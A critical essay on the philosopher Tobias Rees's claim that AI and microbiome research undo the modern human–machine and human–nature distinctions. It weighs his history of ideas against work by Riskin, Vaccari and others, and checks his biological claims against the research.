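# Tobias Rees on the modern concept of the human and how AI challenges it

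## What Rees claims, and where he has said it

Tobias Rees is a philosopher and anthropologist who studies the history of thought, meaning the mostly unnoticed assumptions through which a group of people at a given time understands itself and the world. Since about 2017 he has argued that one of these assumptions, the modern concept of the human, no longer holds. The concept combines two claims. The human–nature distinction is the claim that reason, language or culture lifts humans above animals, plants and mere matter. The human–machine distinction is the claim that humans think and act freely while machines only follow fixed mechanisms. Rees says that Europeans invented this concept in the seventeenth century and that most people still live by it. In his view, research on the microbiome (the community of microorganisms living in and on a body) undoes the human–nature distinction, and AI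 undoes the human–machine distinction.

Rees began as an anthropologist of science. He held a chair at McGill University in Montreal and was then a professor of humanities at the New School in New York. He was also the founding director of Transformations of the Human, a programme at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. He later founded an independent organisation of the same name, and then limn, a studio that combines philosophy, art and technology. According to AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated profile and interview, he became a senior fellow of AI2050 in 2023. AI2050 is a research programme of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Rees is also a senior visiting fellow at Google.

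### How he works

Rees told AI2050 that three questions drive him. Which concepts do people live by without noticing that they inherited them? Can he trace the history of those concepts back to a time when they did not exist? Is anything in the present so new that the inherited concepts cannot describe it?

In practice he tends to begin with the last of these. He explained why to the philosopher Vanessa Rampton, who interviewed him after a 2017 Zurich workshop on his work. He calls himself a fieldworker first. He spends time among researchers, waits for something they took for granted to stop making sense, then looks into where the idea came from. His main example is brain research. He says neuroscientists treated the adult brain as fixed for most of the twentieth century, and so looked for memory and learning in the signalling between existing cells. In the late 1990s researchers found that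 adult brains keep producing neurons, and within ten years the old picture had been abandoned with nothing to replace it. Rees, who was doing fieldwork among brain scientists, began to wonder whether his own discipline's basic concepts of society, culture, and above all the human might be just as short-lived.

All of this rests on historical contingency, the fact that a concept arose at a certain time and could have been different. Rees applies this even to the concept of the body, citing the classicist Bruno Snell's observation that archaic Greek had words for torso, limbs and skin but none for the body as a single thing. Rees told Rampton that people who reply that the Greeks had bodies all the same are treating our own concept as the breakthrough to truth and everyone earlier as ignorant.

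Rees underestimates the objection that a concept can be recent and still describe something that was there all along. Chemists arrived at the concept of oxygen in the 1770s, but people had always breathed it. Showing that the modern concept of the human dates from the 1600s therefore does not show that it is wrong. To show that, Rees has to answer his question about the present by identifying something the concept cannot accommodate. He thinks biology and AI provide it.

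In a review, the anthropologist Nicolas Langlitz raised a different worry, asking whether it helps anyone to cultivate uncertainty when other people are denying climate change. Rees answered in the second part of the interview, *kinds of uncertainty speaking in the name of doubt*. He said that climate deniers reject inquiry, whereas his kind of doubt comes out of inquiry and keeps truth as its measure. This distinguishes the two attitudes well enough, but it is less help in deciding which concepts to give up, since Rees thinks every concept we have is contingent.

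He also says he is not a posthumanist. He thinks posthumanists keep the old ontology (the set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and how they differ) and only remove the human from it, whereas he wants to drop the ontology itself. Yet he told Rampton that he wants to keep the idea that humanity is universal, and that letting go of it would be disastrous. At the time, he raised the problem of how to keep that idea without saying what humans are, but did not solve it.

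### The claim from 2018 to 2025

Rees already draws both distinctions in the interview with Rampton, about as clearly as he has anywhere. He also sees the split between the humanities and the natural sciences in universities as the modern concept of the human turned into buildings and departments. He cautions that AI, microbiome research and climate change each upset the concept in a different way, and that these failures "don't add up to something coherent".

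Rees first made his case to a scientific audience in *How the microbiome challenges our concept of self* (2018), written with the biologists Thomas Bosch and Angela Douglas for *PLoS Biology*. The paper disputes the idea that humans are more than nature, and it does not discuss machines. Rees, Bosch and Douglas argued that microbes help to make up the immune system, the brain and the genome, which biologists had treated as the basis of the individual self. They concluded that life scientists and humanities scholars would have to study the human together.

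In June 2020, Rees extended the argument to politics in *From The Anthropocene To The Microbiocene*, an essay in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. He described COVID-19 as an event of "un-differentiation", because humans are one more animal host for a virus that passes from bats to people. Modern political thought, he argued, had placed political life outside nature, and governments that closed borders against the virus were still acting on that assumption. He added that he was not arguing against lockdowns or science. "Microbiocene" is his name for the present age, viewed in terms of the microbes that created the conditions for all other life.

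Rees, then still at Berggruen, gave the shortest version of the whole claim in an undated Noema interview about "the planetary" with the magazine's deputy editor, Nils Gilman. In the modern concept, humans are "more than nature, other than machines". Rees added a third boundary, between nature and technology, and said that it was failing too. His examples were cochlear implants, which join a device to the nervous system, and technologies made partly of biological processes: synthetic biology (the engineering of new organisms), the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the storage of data in DNA. He also added the failures together, something he had warned against with Rampton, and read the sum as a sign that a 400-year-old formation was entering a period of major change. This is a bolder thesis than a list of separate troubles, and he has mostly kept to it since.

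In *Non-Human Words* (2022), an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Rees shifted his emphasis to AI. He was responding to GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released in May 2020. Such models are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Rees argued that a machine with words breaks the exclusive link between humans and language. He called this a philosophical event, his term for something new that existing concepts cannot describe without breaking down. The essay also contains his most quoted description of AI companies, as "philosophical laboratories", though accidental ones, since hardly anyone in them sets out to do philosophy.

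In August 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation published an interview with Rees about his time at Bellagio, its conference centre in Italy. In it, he proposed using the word "intelligence" in the plural. He said AI is the second thing in history, after humans, to be capable of intelligence, knowledge and language.

In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a February 2025 interview with Noema's editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, Rees gave a longer series of intelligent things, which included bacteria, octopuses, Earth systems and even the spiral arms of galaxies. This does not fit very well with his claim that AI ends an epoch. If intelligence is that common, AI is only the latest of many intelligent things, and it is hard to see why it should end an epoch when the octopus did not. Rees's best reply would probably be that the octopus was never supposed to be a machine. The interview supports that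 reading, because its main addition is the idea of in-betweenness. By this he means that AI has some qualities of living or thinking beings and some of machines, and reduces to neither. His example is agency. People used to assume that only something alive, with an inner life, could act on its own account. He thinks AI systems do this without being alive and without consciousness in the usual sense.

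Rees also presented the claim in a lecture at the University of Freiburg on 28 October 2025, titled *Artificial Intelligence and the 2500-year-old project called Europe*. Its theme was that AI "provincializes" Europe, meaning that concepts Europeans took for universal turn out to be local inventions. Rees traced the concepts that AI unsettles back to Parmenides, in a line that had kept evolving through many ruptures. The break of the 1600s, where his earlier statements began the story, looks more like an episode in this longer history.

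A month later he gave two talks at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to the university's account, *SHAPE x STEM Talk Series* (2025), he spoke on 25 November about AI and the division between human, nature and machine. The next day he asked what the university had been, and said that scholars should aim for "postdisciplinarity" because collaboration between existing disciplines was no longer enough. This extends his point about departments in the Rampton interview to what scholars should do. By then he had left academia because, the University of Freiburg reports, he considers it nineteenth-century infrastructure and an obstacle to research on what is new.

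Rees also gave a talk in these years called *Neither Human nor Machine* at a Berggruen Institute event, with the philosopher Zhan Yiwen of Beijing Normal University as commentator. The announcement is undated, but it describes Rees as the founder of limn, so the talk must have come after the Bellagio interview, when he was still running his previous organisation. The abstract restates the idea of in-betweenness without adding to it.

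### Philosophers in the laboratory

Rees wants philosophers and artists to work where new technologies are being built. He has been trying to arrange this since at least February 2019, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation began a three-year grant of $226,667 for his "AI and the Human" fellowship at Berggruen. According to the foundation's *Transformations of the Human*, junior philosophers and social scientists were to spend their days in AI laboratories and look for philosophical questions in the engineers' ordinary work. One of them, Jacob Browning, asked what it would mean to program a computer that cares. He planned to observe engineers at MIT and New York University and record how they discussed the idea, even if they rejected it as unfeasible.

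On a podcast called *In the Wild*, Rees invites AI researchers to describe their work. He compares it with the history of concepts such as organism, machine and society, and tells them which parts fall outside that history. He says the researchers often love it.

Rees wants more than conversation because, as he told AI2050, most laboratories build AI as a machine. They extend the automation that began in the industrial revolution to work that only people could do. He says he understands the impulse and has no critique to offer, but thinks it is a mistake to stop there. His counterexample is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Because it had never studied human games, it found moves outside the human tradition, and players who learned from it could think about chess in ways they could not before. Rees would like engineers to build more systems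 that are meant to make new ways of thinking possible.

In the Bellagio interview, Rees also complained that people assess AI by how well it matches humans, and he asked for tests of what is *not* human in its intelligence. He did not say what such tests would measure. For AlphaZero, one could count the good moves that no human master would have considered, but the equivalent for a system that writes prose or gives advice is much less obvious.

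Rees's model for the institution he has in mind is the Bauhaus, the school that the architect Walter Gropius founded in Germany in 1919. Gropius saw glass, steel and concrete as a break with the nineteenth century and thought that artists had a duty to find out what could be made with them. Rees wants "philosophical R&D labs" that would do the same with AI. When Gardels asked him for a concrete example of such a lab, he said that giving one was difficult and talked about the Bauhaus instead. The video that ran with the interview, *overflow*, may be a better guide. In it, limn's AI system, prompted to categorise an ambiguous drawing, tries one category after another without settling. This is recognisably art, but it is harder to say whether work of this kind produces new concepts that anyone else can use.

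In the *Daedalus* essay, Rees called it naive to think that anyone can regulate the new world with the old concepts. At a meeting at Bellagio, a European Commission official said that nobody should build systems that humans cannot fully understand and control. Rees objected that this was not so easy, and the official replied, "Then don't build them." Rees found the exchange a bit shocking. He proposes that builders and regulators work closely together, which is sensible, but he offered no rule to replace the official's. Nor did he name an existing law that goes wrong because its drafters held a seventeenth-century idea of the human. The closest he comes is suggesting that lawmakers stop thinking of society as territorial and exclusively human.

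### The objection about his interests

The writer Doug Belshaw read the 2025 interview several times and decided that it was "bollocks". In *Philosophically discontinuous times?* he advises readers to follow the money when someone announces a radically different future in large, vague words, and he points to limn, AI2050 and Google. He also thinks that people who divide history into epochs usually don't know what they are talking about. Belshaw calls Rees a former editor of Noema. Noema's and the Berggruen Institute's biographies of him don't list that job, but Rees used to direct a programme at the institute, which publishes the magazine.

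Rees's ties to Google and Schmidt Sciences are real, but they do not explain where his argument came from. He had already drawn both distinctions, and thought both were failing, by the time of the interview with Rampton, several years before the AI2050 fellowship. Google and Schmidt Sciences may have taken an interest in him because he was saying such things, which would be a different and milder worry. His own stake is clearest in the programme. He says in the 2025 interview that philosophical R&D labs will not appear without strategic investments, and he runs such a lab, which is a reason to discount that part of his argument.

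Belshaw has a point about the language too. Rees offers no argument for the intelligence of galaxies, and a phrase like "It leaves us in the open" could mean almost anything. But the two distinctions are definite claims about what people in the 1600s thought and what microbes and machines can do, which historians, biologists and linguists can check.

Rees anticipated part of the complaint. He told Gardels that critics say he makes AI sound like a philosophical project while the companies that build it have very different motives. Rees did not dispute the motives. He answered that he deliberately gives AI "philosophical and poetic dignity" because it has the potential to be an extraordinary philosophical event, and because philosophers, artists and writers have the task of making that potential visible. This answer is candid, but it weakens his case. He is describing the break as a possibility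 he is promoting, though elsewhere in the interview he presents it as a fact that has already made the old concepts insufficient. Rees also argues from motive himself, which is no better than objecting to his view because of the companies' motives. He told Gardels that people who doubt that AI is really intelligent are almost always acting on a defensive impulse, a nostalgia for human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ in kind from everything else.

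## How Rees dates the modern human, and what historians say

Rees tells the history behind his claim most fully in his 2022 *Daedalus* essay. He tells it as a history of language because many critics of GPT-3 say that it does not understand meaning, and he wants to show that the idea they rely on, that language is about meaning, is only about a century old. He divides European thought into three epochs to make this case.

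### Three epochs of words

Rees calls the first epoch, from Plato and Aristotle to about 1300, "words and being". He says people in this period saw visible things as unstable copies of eternal ideas, which a divine reason, or *logos*, had produced. They believed humans could speak because they had received a spark of the same logos. They therefore thought they could learn more about how reality was organised by studying the structure of language and thought than by looking at things. In this view, humans were one part of a cosmos that included everything, and their role in it was to have language.

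In Rees's account, this picture began to fail when the philosophers known as nominalists suggested that words are conventions people made up. If so, analysing words reveals nothing about things, and it becomes unclear how anyone can know the natural world. Descartes and Hobbes answered in the seventeenth century that humans gain knowledge by naming things and putting them in order. This is the epoch of "words and things". Language became a tool that only humans had, and they used it on nature, a realm of animals, plants and matter that worked on mechanical principles. The human being became a knower who stood apart from the world instead of having a place in it.

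The third epoch, "words and meaning", grew out of the social changes of the eighteenth century, when feudalism was breaking down, the churches were losing influence and young people were leaving the countryside for the city. Rees says Europeans stopped looking for the truth about a person in a type, such as the choleric or the melancholic, and started looking for it in what made that person different from everyone else. Philosophers followed around 1900. Immanuel Kant had argued that the mind can only experience the world through a fixed set of categories. According to Rees, the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer replied that these categories are symbols, which humans invent and stabilise. The human came to be seen as the maker of meaning, who uses language to give meaning to a world that has none of its own. Humans were still considered exceptional, since only they could do this.

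Rees does not see any of this as progress. He says the ancients thought as carefully as Descartes, but that the modern view of reality was "simply unthinkable" with the concepts they had.

Some of Rees's details are wrong, and a few of the mistakes matter. He dates Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* to 1630 instead of 1637, which changes very little. He also puts Peter Abelard alongside William of Ockham in the early fourteenth century, but Abelard died in 1142. Clerics had therefore known the idea that words are conventions for more than 150 years before the date when Rees says the ancient picture was first challenged.

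The passage Rees quotes from Aristotle is also a problem. In it, Aristotle says that different peoples use different sounds, but that the experiences those sounds stand for and the things experienced are the same for everyone. Aristotle does not mention a divine logos there, and Rees adds it in his commentary.

Rees also writes that personal reflections on everyday life, from boredom to disease, are "nowhere to be found" before the second half of the eighteenth century. This is false, since Michel de Montaigne was publishing essays about his own fears, habits and illnesses in the 1580s. The historian of science Jessica Riskin mentions in *Frolicsome Engines* (2016) that Montaigne also kept a travel diary, where he continued to record trick fountains after they had begun to bore him. Rees himself gave a much earlier date in the 2025 interview with Gardels. Following Bruno Snell, he found some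 of the first explorations of subjective experience in the poems of Sappho, who lived more than two thousand years before the eighteenth century.

Cassirer, by contrast, comes too late. Rees dates the new concept of the human to around 1900 in the essay and to the late nineteenth century in the interview, but Cassirer was born in 1874 and only began to publish his *Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* in 1923. The image of humans as "thrown" into a meaningless world is also much closer to Martin Heidegger, with whom Cassirer publicly disagreed at Davos in 1929. The later date doesn't weaken Rees's point against the critics of GPT-3, since it makes their concept of the human even newer. But these mismatches suggest that Rees uses Cassirer's name for a mood that several philosophers shared or argued about.

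### Descartes's two tests

Rees has better evidence for the 1630s, the date that matters most to him, because Part Five of the *Discourse* does contain the distinction he is looking for. In it, Descartes summarises a treatise that he had held back after the Church condemned Galileo. He asks his readers to see the body as a machine that God made, far better ordered than any automaton a craftsman could build. He then argues that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that there would be two sure ways to detect a machine even if it looked and behaved as much like a human as possible.

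One is speech. Descartes accepts that a machine could utter words that suit the occasion. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place, and cry that you have hurt it when you touch it in another. But he cannot imagine a machine that arranges words in varied ways to reply to the meaning of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human can.

The other test is the ability to act well in any situation. A machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument", meaning that it can be used in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanical organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible", which at the time meant practically impossible, for one machine to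 have enough arrangements to handle everything in life.

So the second test depends on an estimate of how much variety someone could build into a machine. A little further on, Descartes also makes a metaphysical claim, that the rational soul cannot come from the power of matter and God must create it specially. But he presents the tests as ones an observer could apply without settling where the soul comes from.

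Descartes then applies both tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but give no sign of thinking what they say, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. Some animals are better than us at particular tasks, but a clock made only of wheels and springs also keeps time more accurately than we can. He infers that animals have no reason at all, and that nature acts in them through the arrangement of their organs. His motive is partly religious, as he fears that people who think animal souls are like ours will conclude that they have no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants do.

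Rees quotes the passage on animals at length but leaves out the tests, which come immediately before it. The omission is strange in an essay about a machine that uses language. The tests are the best evidence he could have for dating the human–machine distinction to the 1630s.

### Where Descartes drew the line

Rees sums up the *Discourse* as "Here the human, there the world," but Descartes drew the line "straight down the middle of human beings", as Riskin (2015) puts it in *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man*, a draft of her book *The Restless Clock*. He put the human body on the same side as animals and clocks, and only the rational soul on the other. Rees's formula, that humans are more than nature and other than machines, seems to set two boundaries, but Descartes needed only one because he already saw nature as a kind of machinery.

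In *Dissolving Nature* (2012), the philosopher Andrés Vaccari argues that this made Descartes the first architect of posthumanism, the view that no firm line separates organisms from machines or humans from either. Vaccari looks mainly at Descartes's physiology, which compared the nerves to the pipes of a garden fountain, the fluid in them to the water, and the rational soul to the fountaineer who stands at the tanks and redirects the flow. On this model, a living body is a collection of moving parts, without the internal source of unity that Aristotle had given it. The model also leaves it unclear what a human is, because a soul without a body would be more like an angel and a body without a soul is a machine. Vaccari concludes that the human, for Descartes, has no essence of its own and is an accidental meeting of two different substances.

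This argument is persuasive about the body, but it damages Rees's claim less than it seems to, because Descartes still reserved reason and an immortal soul for humans, and Rees's claim depends on little more than that. Vaccari is also unsure how much of the change to credit to Descartes. He begins by tracing it to "a specific historical origin" and ends by calling Descartes's thesis "not a point of origin but a node of complication", since clockmakers and automaton builders had already been mixing the categories.

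He adds that Descartes thought it very unlikely that God had made everything for our sake. Yet critics still blame Descartes for a human-centred view of nature that contributes to ecological crises, according to Gilby (2025) in *God's Machines*.

Hobbes is a much worse fit as a founder of human exceptionalism. Rees says that Hobbes and Descartes argued in parallel, "as if coordinating their efforts across a distance", and quotes Hobbes saying that names make humans capable of science and that beasts lack it for want of names. That supports a distinction between humans and animals. But in *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes also defined reasoning as reckoning, the adding and subtracting of names, and he opened the book by comparing the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings. If reasoning is calculation, it is hard to see why a machine could never do it, so the theory of language that Rees admires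 in Hobbes is also a theory of how thinking could be mechanical. In his objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, published in 1641, Hobbes even suggested that the mind might be nothing but motion in parts of the body.

### What people thought a machine was

In the 2025 interview, Rees describes the machine side of the distinction as "lifeless, mechanical things", closed and determined, and dates the whole distinction to the 1630s. Riskin's research makes this hard to accept, because the machines Descartes knew best were lively. Medieval churches had mechanical Christs that rolled their eyes, and from the late thirteenth century the castle of Hesdin had devices that soaked visitors or covered them in flour. Descartes lived for a time at Saint-Germain-en-Laye and, Riskin says, almost certainly visited the royal grottoes there. His treatise describes such a grotto, where a visitor steps on a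 tile and a figure of Diana hides in the reeds. If he follows her, Neptune comes forward with a trident. Descartes used this example to explain how objects that act on the senses set a living body in motion. In *Machines in the Garden* (2019), Riskin argues that machines of this kind closely informed Descartes's separation of mind from body.

The idea of the machine as closed and unresponsive is easier to find two centuries later. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, had to be a fraud because a real machine could not respond to its opponent's moves. He was right that it was a fraud, since there was a man inside. But Riskin points out that Descartes had assumed machines could be responsive, and so did the engineering students to whom she assigned Poe's essay. Rees's idea of a machine is closer to Poe's than to Descartes's.

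Riskin says that Descartes did remove soul from matter, so that bits of matter move only when other bits push them. On this view, a fountain could respond to a visitor without wanting anything. Theologians adopted this idea of passive machinery because it needed a God to design it and set it going. Philosophers who did not want science to depend on God in that way needed a more active kind of machine. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz pointed out that the German word for the balance of a clock, *Unruhe*, also means disquiet, and thought our bodies were restless in the same way.

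Riskin therefore agrees with Rees about the century but not about what happened in it. She argues that the view of humans as machines and the view of humans as irreducible to any machine emerged together, each in response to the other, and that most people today hold both without noticing. Rees defines the epoch by one side of this long argument. *Stanford historian examines age-old inquiry about what it means to be 'living'*, a Stanford News article about her research, reports that the seventeenth-century discussion was more about what kind of machines humans were than about whether they were machines.

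The other side also had a bestseller, *Man a Machine* (1747), in which the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie tried to show that every feature of the mind or soul was a function of bodily machinery. Riskin says his reasons were mostly moral, and that he wanted to humble the grand Cartesian self by returning it to nature. La Mettrie had already left France after earlier writings got him into trouble. *Man a Machine* then forced him out of the Netherlands, and he took refuge at the court of Frederick the Great.

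Rees could reply that La Mettrie attacked the modern concept because it was dominant. Riskin gives him some support, since she says the Cartesian models of science and the self kept a kind of sway even as people increasingly rejected them. The best defence of the 400-year epoch is probably that a concept can set the terms of a debate even when many people reject it. But Rees usually makes a stronger claim, describing the human–machine distinction as one of the most taken-for-granted assumptions of the modern period. La Mettrie's bestselling attack on it suggests that not everyone took it for granted.

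The historian Steven Shapin, reviewing Riskin's *The Restless Clock* in the London Review of Books in December 2016, writes that every past view of humans and machines was contested in its own time. He applies this to Riskin too, who he thinks exaggerates how common automata were. Descartes may well have been in a minority in denying thought and language to animals. Montaigne, two generations earlier, believed some animals had both, and wondered what his cat thought of him.

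Shapin also doubts that such theories affect daily life much. The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, a follower of Descartes, once kicked a pregnant dog and told his shocked companions that it felt nothing. But Descartes himself treated his own dog, Monsieur Grat, with affection. This is a problem for Rees's method. He calls the *Discourse* the statement of a new "structure of experience", but his evidence is nearly all from philosophers. What Descartes wrote is weak evidence of what most people experienced, since he did not consistently live by it himself.

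David Bates (2024), in *An Artificial History of Natural Intelligence*, reads the same period differently, arguing that since the seventeenth century humans have come to know themselves through their machines. He discusses Hobbes in a chapter on "spiritual automata", and he does not think Descartes simply opposed mind to body. In an earlier article, *Cartesian Robotics*, he presented the Cartesian soul as something that interrupts the body's automatic thinking so that the whole organism can adapt. If Bates is right, AI is the latest in a series of machines that have led people to redefine themselves. It could still be the most important of them, but Rees would have to show why this redefinition ends the series.

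### Was the human special before Descartes?

Human exceptionalism looks much older than 1637. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that humans are the only animals with logos. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over the other creatures. Vaccari, following the philosopher Gary Steiner, notes that Descartes shared the Christian tradition's belief that nature is of a lower order than the human soul.

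Rees does not deal with this objection directly, but his answer is clear enough from the essay. He grants that the ancients thought language was special to humans. But before 1600, he writes, language "defined the role of humans in the nature-cosmos", and only afterwards did it set them apart from nature. In Aristotle's cosmos, humans could rank above other creatures and still be part of nature, whereas Descartes's thinking subject is separate from it.

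This is a real difference, though not all the older texts fit it. In *The Artificiality of Natural Intelligence with David Bates*, an undated radio conversation, the literary scholar Robert Harrison and Bates discuss the ode on man in Sophocles's *Antigone*, from the fifth century BC. The chorus sings that nothing is stranger than a human being, who crosses winter seas, traps birds and tames animals. Harrison and Bates take this as an early picture of a creature removed from any natural home. They interpret Sophocles through Heidegger, so they may be reading a modern idea into an old play. Still, the ode does not obviously describe a creature with a well-defined role.

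Rees's answer also weakens his claim that human exceptionalism began in the seventeenth century. If humans were already considered the only animals with reason, then the view of nature changed more than the view of humans. People came to see nature as machinery without purposes. That was an important change, and it set humans further apart, but what made them special stayed much the same. His dating works better for the distinction between humans and machines. Riskin finds that before Descartes people saw no opposition between machinery and spirit, so they had little reason to define humans against machines.

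### Four hundred years or 2,500

Rees has since made the chronology harder to follow. In the 2025 interview he describes an epoch that was stable for "almost 400 years", and lists seventeen concepts that he says people introduced to capture what is unique about humans, most of them between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. The list includes truth and politics, although Aristotle had already written a book about politics. It also includes art, consciousness and society, but in the abstract of his Freiburg lecture that autumn, published by the university, those last three belong to the 2,500-year-old European project.

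The two accounts are compatible if the modern concept of the human is the latest version of an older European one, and Rees may well mean this. But the abstract describes the concepts as having "continuously evolved" through every rupture, while in *Daedalus* he stressed that the moderns could think what the ancients could not. His claim that AI ends an epoch depends on the *Daedalus* account. If the European concept of the human kept evolving through Ockham, Descartes and Cassirer, it could keep evolving through AI.

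## Does biology undo the line between humans and nature?

Rees has to find something in the present that the modern concept of the human cannot accommodate, however old that concept is. His main evidence against the line between humans and nature is the microbiome. He presented it most carefully in the 2018 *PLoS Biology* essay with Thomas Bosch and Angela Douglas, and he has been less careful with the biology since.

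### Microbes in the immune system, the brain and the genome

Rees and colleagues say that biologists have found the basis of the individual self in three places. The adaptive immune system distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones, the brain underlies personality and thought, and the genome is unique to each person apart from identical twins. They argue that microbes affect all three. They cite an estimate that about half the cells in a human body are microbial, although these microbes together weigh only a few hundred grams.

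The evidence on immunity is the strongest. Microbes change how many immune cells of each type a person has and how active those cells are, though they do not change the reshuffling of genes that gives each person a unique set of immune receptors. Some gut microbes increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain inflammation, and suppress other T cells that promote it. Fatty acids that microbes release as waste prompt other immune cells to secrete protective antibodies. So what the body attacks, and how strongly, depends partly on organisms that immunologists used to class as foreign.

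The essay's evidence about the brain comes mostly from rodents. Changes in their gut microbes are associated with changes in cognition, social behaviour and responses that resemble anxiety and depression. Rees and colleagues admit that some of these effects may be indirect, for example through nutrition. They still see "profound implications" for the philosophical understanding of the human self, which is a large conclusion to draw from research mostly on rodents.

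Rees and colleagues make a more interesting argument about the genome. Microbes in the body carry far more genes than the human genome does, and some of those genes affect how people digest food or respond to drugs. If each person reliably inherited a particular set of microbes, biologists could count the microbes as an "honorary self" and keep the old picture of the self. But the microbes vary independently of a person's own genes, and they change over time. Rees and colleagues conclude that the human genome cannot define the self. But this variability also counts against their argument, because something that changes with a person's diet looks more like part of the surroundings than part of the person.

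Rees and colleagues argue that microbes are "coconstituting" humans, rather than merely influencing them from outside as the environment does. The human–nature distinction has justified separate university faculties of arts and sciences since the eighteenth century. They argue that if humans depend on microbes, humans are not "more than mere nature", and the division between the faculties loses its basis. They call for a new kind of joint research, not a takeover of the humanities by biologists.

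### Six meanings of "self"

Three philosophers of science, Parke, Calcott and O'Malley, replied in the same journal that September with *A cautionary note for claims about the microbiome's impact on the "self"* (2018). They counted six meanings of "self" in the essay: the three biological ones, the uniqueness of the human species, the first-person experience of being a self, and agency or free will. A discovery about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. In their example, DNA left at a crime scene identifies the criminal, but a court excuses her because she was not "herself" at the time.

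Parke and colleagues also objected to treating the whole microbiome as a single cause. Nobody knows what most of these microbes do, and many are inactive or only passing through. They wrote that such microbes constitute a human about as much as ticks or fleas do.

They also did not see why the humanities needed an overhaul. In the nineteenth century, scientists discovered that microbes are everywhere and that specific ones cause contagious diseases. H. G. Wells used this in *The War of the Worlds*, but scholars in the humanities carried on much as before. Something similar seems to be happening with the microbiome. In *Gut thinking*, Lucas (2018) used research on gut microbes to argue that mental health is not only in the head, and proposed that scholars pay more attention to bodily sensation, for instance in walking interviews. But she said she did not want to abolish the boundaries between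 disciplines.

The idea is also older than Rees's account suggests. In *René Dubos, the Autochthonous Flora, and the Discovery of the Microbiome*, Rasmussen (2022) argues that the bacteriologist René Dubos was already describing gut microbes as an integral part of the body in the 1960s. Other biologists credited him with this in the 1970s, but nobody hailed it as a revolution. Rees could rightly reply that cheap gene sequencing has since revealed far more about these microbes, but his philosophical argument rests only on the body's dependence on them, which Dubos had described.

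### The authors' answer

In *The microbiome and the human*, Rees, Bosch and Douglas (2018) conceded most of the biological points. They agreed "entirely" that it is problematic to call the whole microbiome a cause, since species differ in their effects and the effects differ between hosts. They had used coconstitution to mean that humans and microbes are physiologically integrated, which does not make them a single evolutionary unit. They also quoted as their own a statement that the things thought to define an individual "would not function without their microbes". Those words are not in their earlier essay. Parke and colleagues wrote them while trying to interpret it.

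They may have conceded too much, since *Can communities cause?* (2019) argues that a microbial community as a whole could affect its host's health. But affecting health is very different from affecting what makes humans human.

Rees and colleagues conceded nothing on the philosophy and accused their critics of assuming, however implicitly, that the human and nature are different realms. The accusation has some basis, because Parke and colleagues did contrast "our biological constitution" with mental, emotional and cultural resources. But asking two different questions about something doesn't commit anyone to two kinds of substance. A person can ask what a banknote is made of and what it is worth without believing that its value is a second material. Parke and colleagues also cited the theory of the extended mind, on which a smartphone can be part of someone's mind. They would be unlikely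 to take that theory seriously if they wanted to keep the mind apart from matter.

So I think a good answer would say which meaning of "self" the microbes undermine, and how. Rees and colleagues did not answer the charge of equivocation, because they instead repeated the inference their critics had questioned, that humans are not more than nature because the brain is partly integrated with microbes.

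### What co-constitution would have to add

Humans also depend on oxygen and food, and nobody thinks this abolishes human distinctiveness. The dependence on oxygen is stricter than the dependence on microbes. Rees wrote in his Microbiocene essay that no known organism could exist or function without its microbes, but laboratories keep germ-free mice. These mice are abnormal in several ways, but they can live without microbes, whereas no mouse can live without oxygen.

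Co-constitution would challenge the line between humans and nature more than dependence does only if microbes were working parts of a capacity such as reason or language, roughly as neurons are. Even that would not be enough to undo the line, because neurons are natural too, and other animals have them. People who believe in an immaterial soul already have to explain what neurons are for, and people who reject such a soul already think that reason is part of nature, so it is hard to see why microbes should change either view.

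Calling humans "more than nature" can mean that they stand outside nature, or that they are part of it but can do things nothing else in it can. Microbes are evidence against the first reading, as is nearly everything else in biology since Darwin, but not against the second. Rees himself draws this distinction when he contrasts Aristotle's view of humans with the modern one. At most, then, the microbiome supports a return to Aristotle's view that humans are a distinctive part of nature.

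### Do gut microbes shape the human mind?

Rees has since made a stronger claim, which would support his argument if it were true. He told Gilman that gut bacteria produce most neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, so the food Gilman eats breeds the bacteria that produce his state of mind. *Ignorance as an accomplishment* (Timofejev, 2020) quotes him saying the same specifically about neurotransmitters in the brain.

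This is wrong. Marano, Conci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Microbiota Dysbiosis and the Gut-Brain Axis in Psychiatric Disorders* that the gut does produce more than 90% of the body's serotonin, but that most of it comes from the body's own cells in the gut lining. Neither serotonin in the blood nor dopamine from the gut readily enters the brain, which makes its own serotonin from the amino acid tryptophan. Germ-free mice have less of the neurotransmitter GABA in their gut and blood, but the usual amount in their brains.

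Microbes can still affect the brain indirectly, for example by changing how much tryptophan is available or by sending signals along the vagus nerve, which connects gut and brain. In a 2011 experiment that Marano and colleagues describe, a strain of *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* changed anxious behaviour in mice, and the effect disappeared when researchers cut the nerve. But according to *The Neurogenic Niche*, a 2026 review, the same strain did not change stress or cognitive performance in healthy volunteers. Marano and colleagues conclude that human studies mostly show associations between gut microbes and psychiatric symptoms, without establishing which causes which.

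The best human evidence concerns depression. In *Clinical effects of probiotic supplementation on depressive symptom severity in adults*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine randomised trials with 460 participants. Probiotics reduced symptoms by 0.43 standard deviations on average, a modest effect, but the expected result of a new trial ranged from a large benefit to a slight worsening. In most of the trials, participants took probiotics on top of existing treatment.

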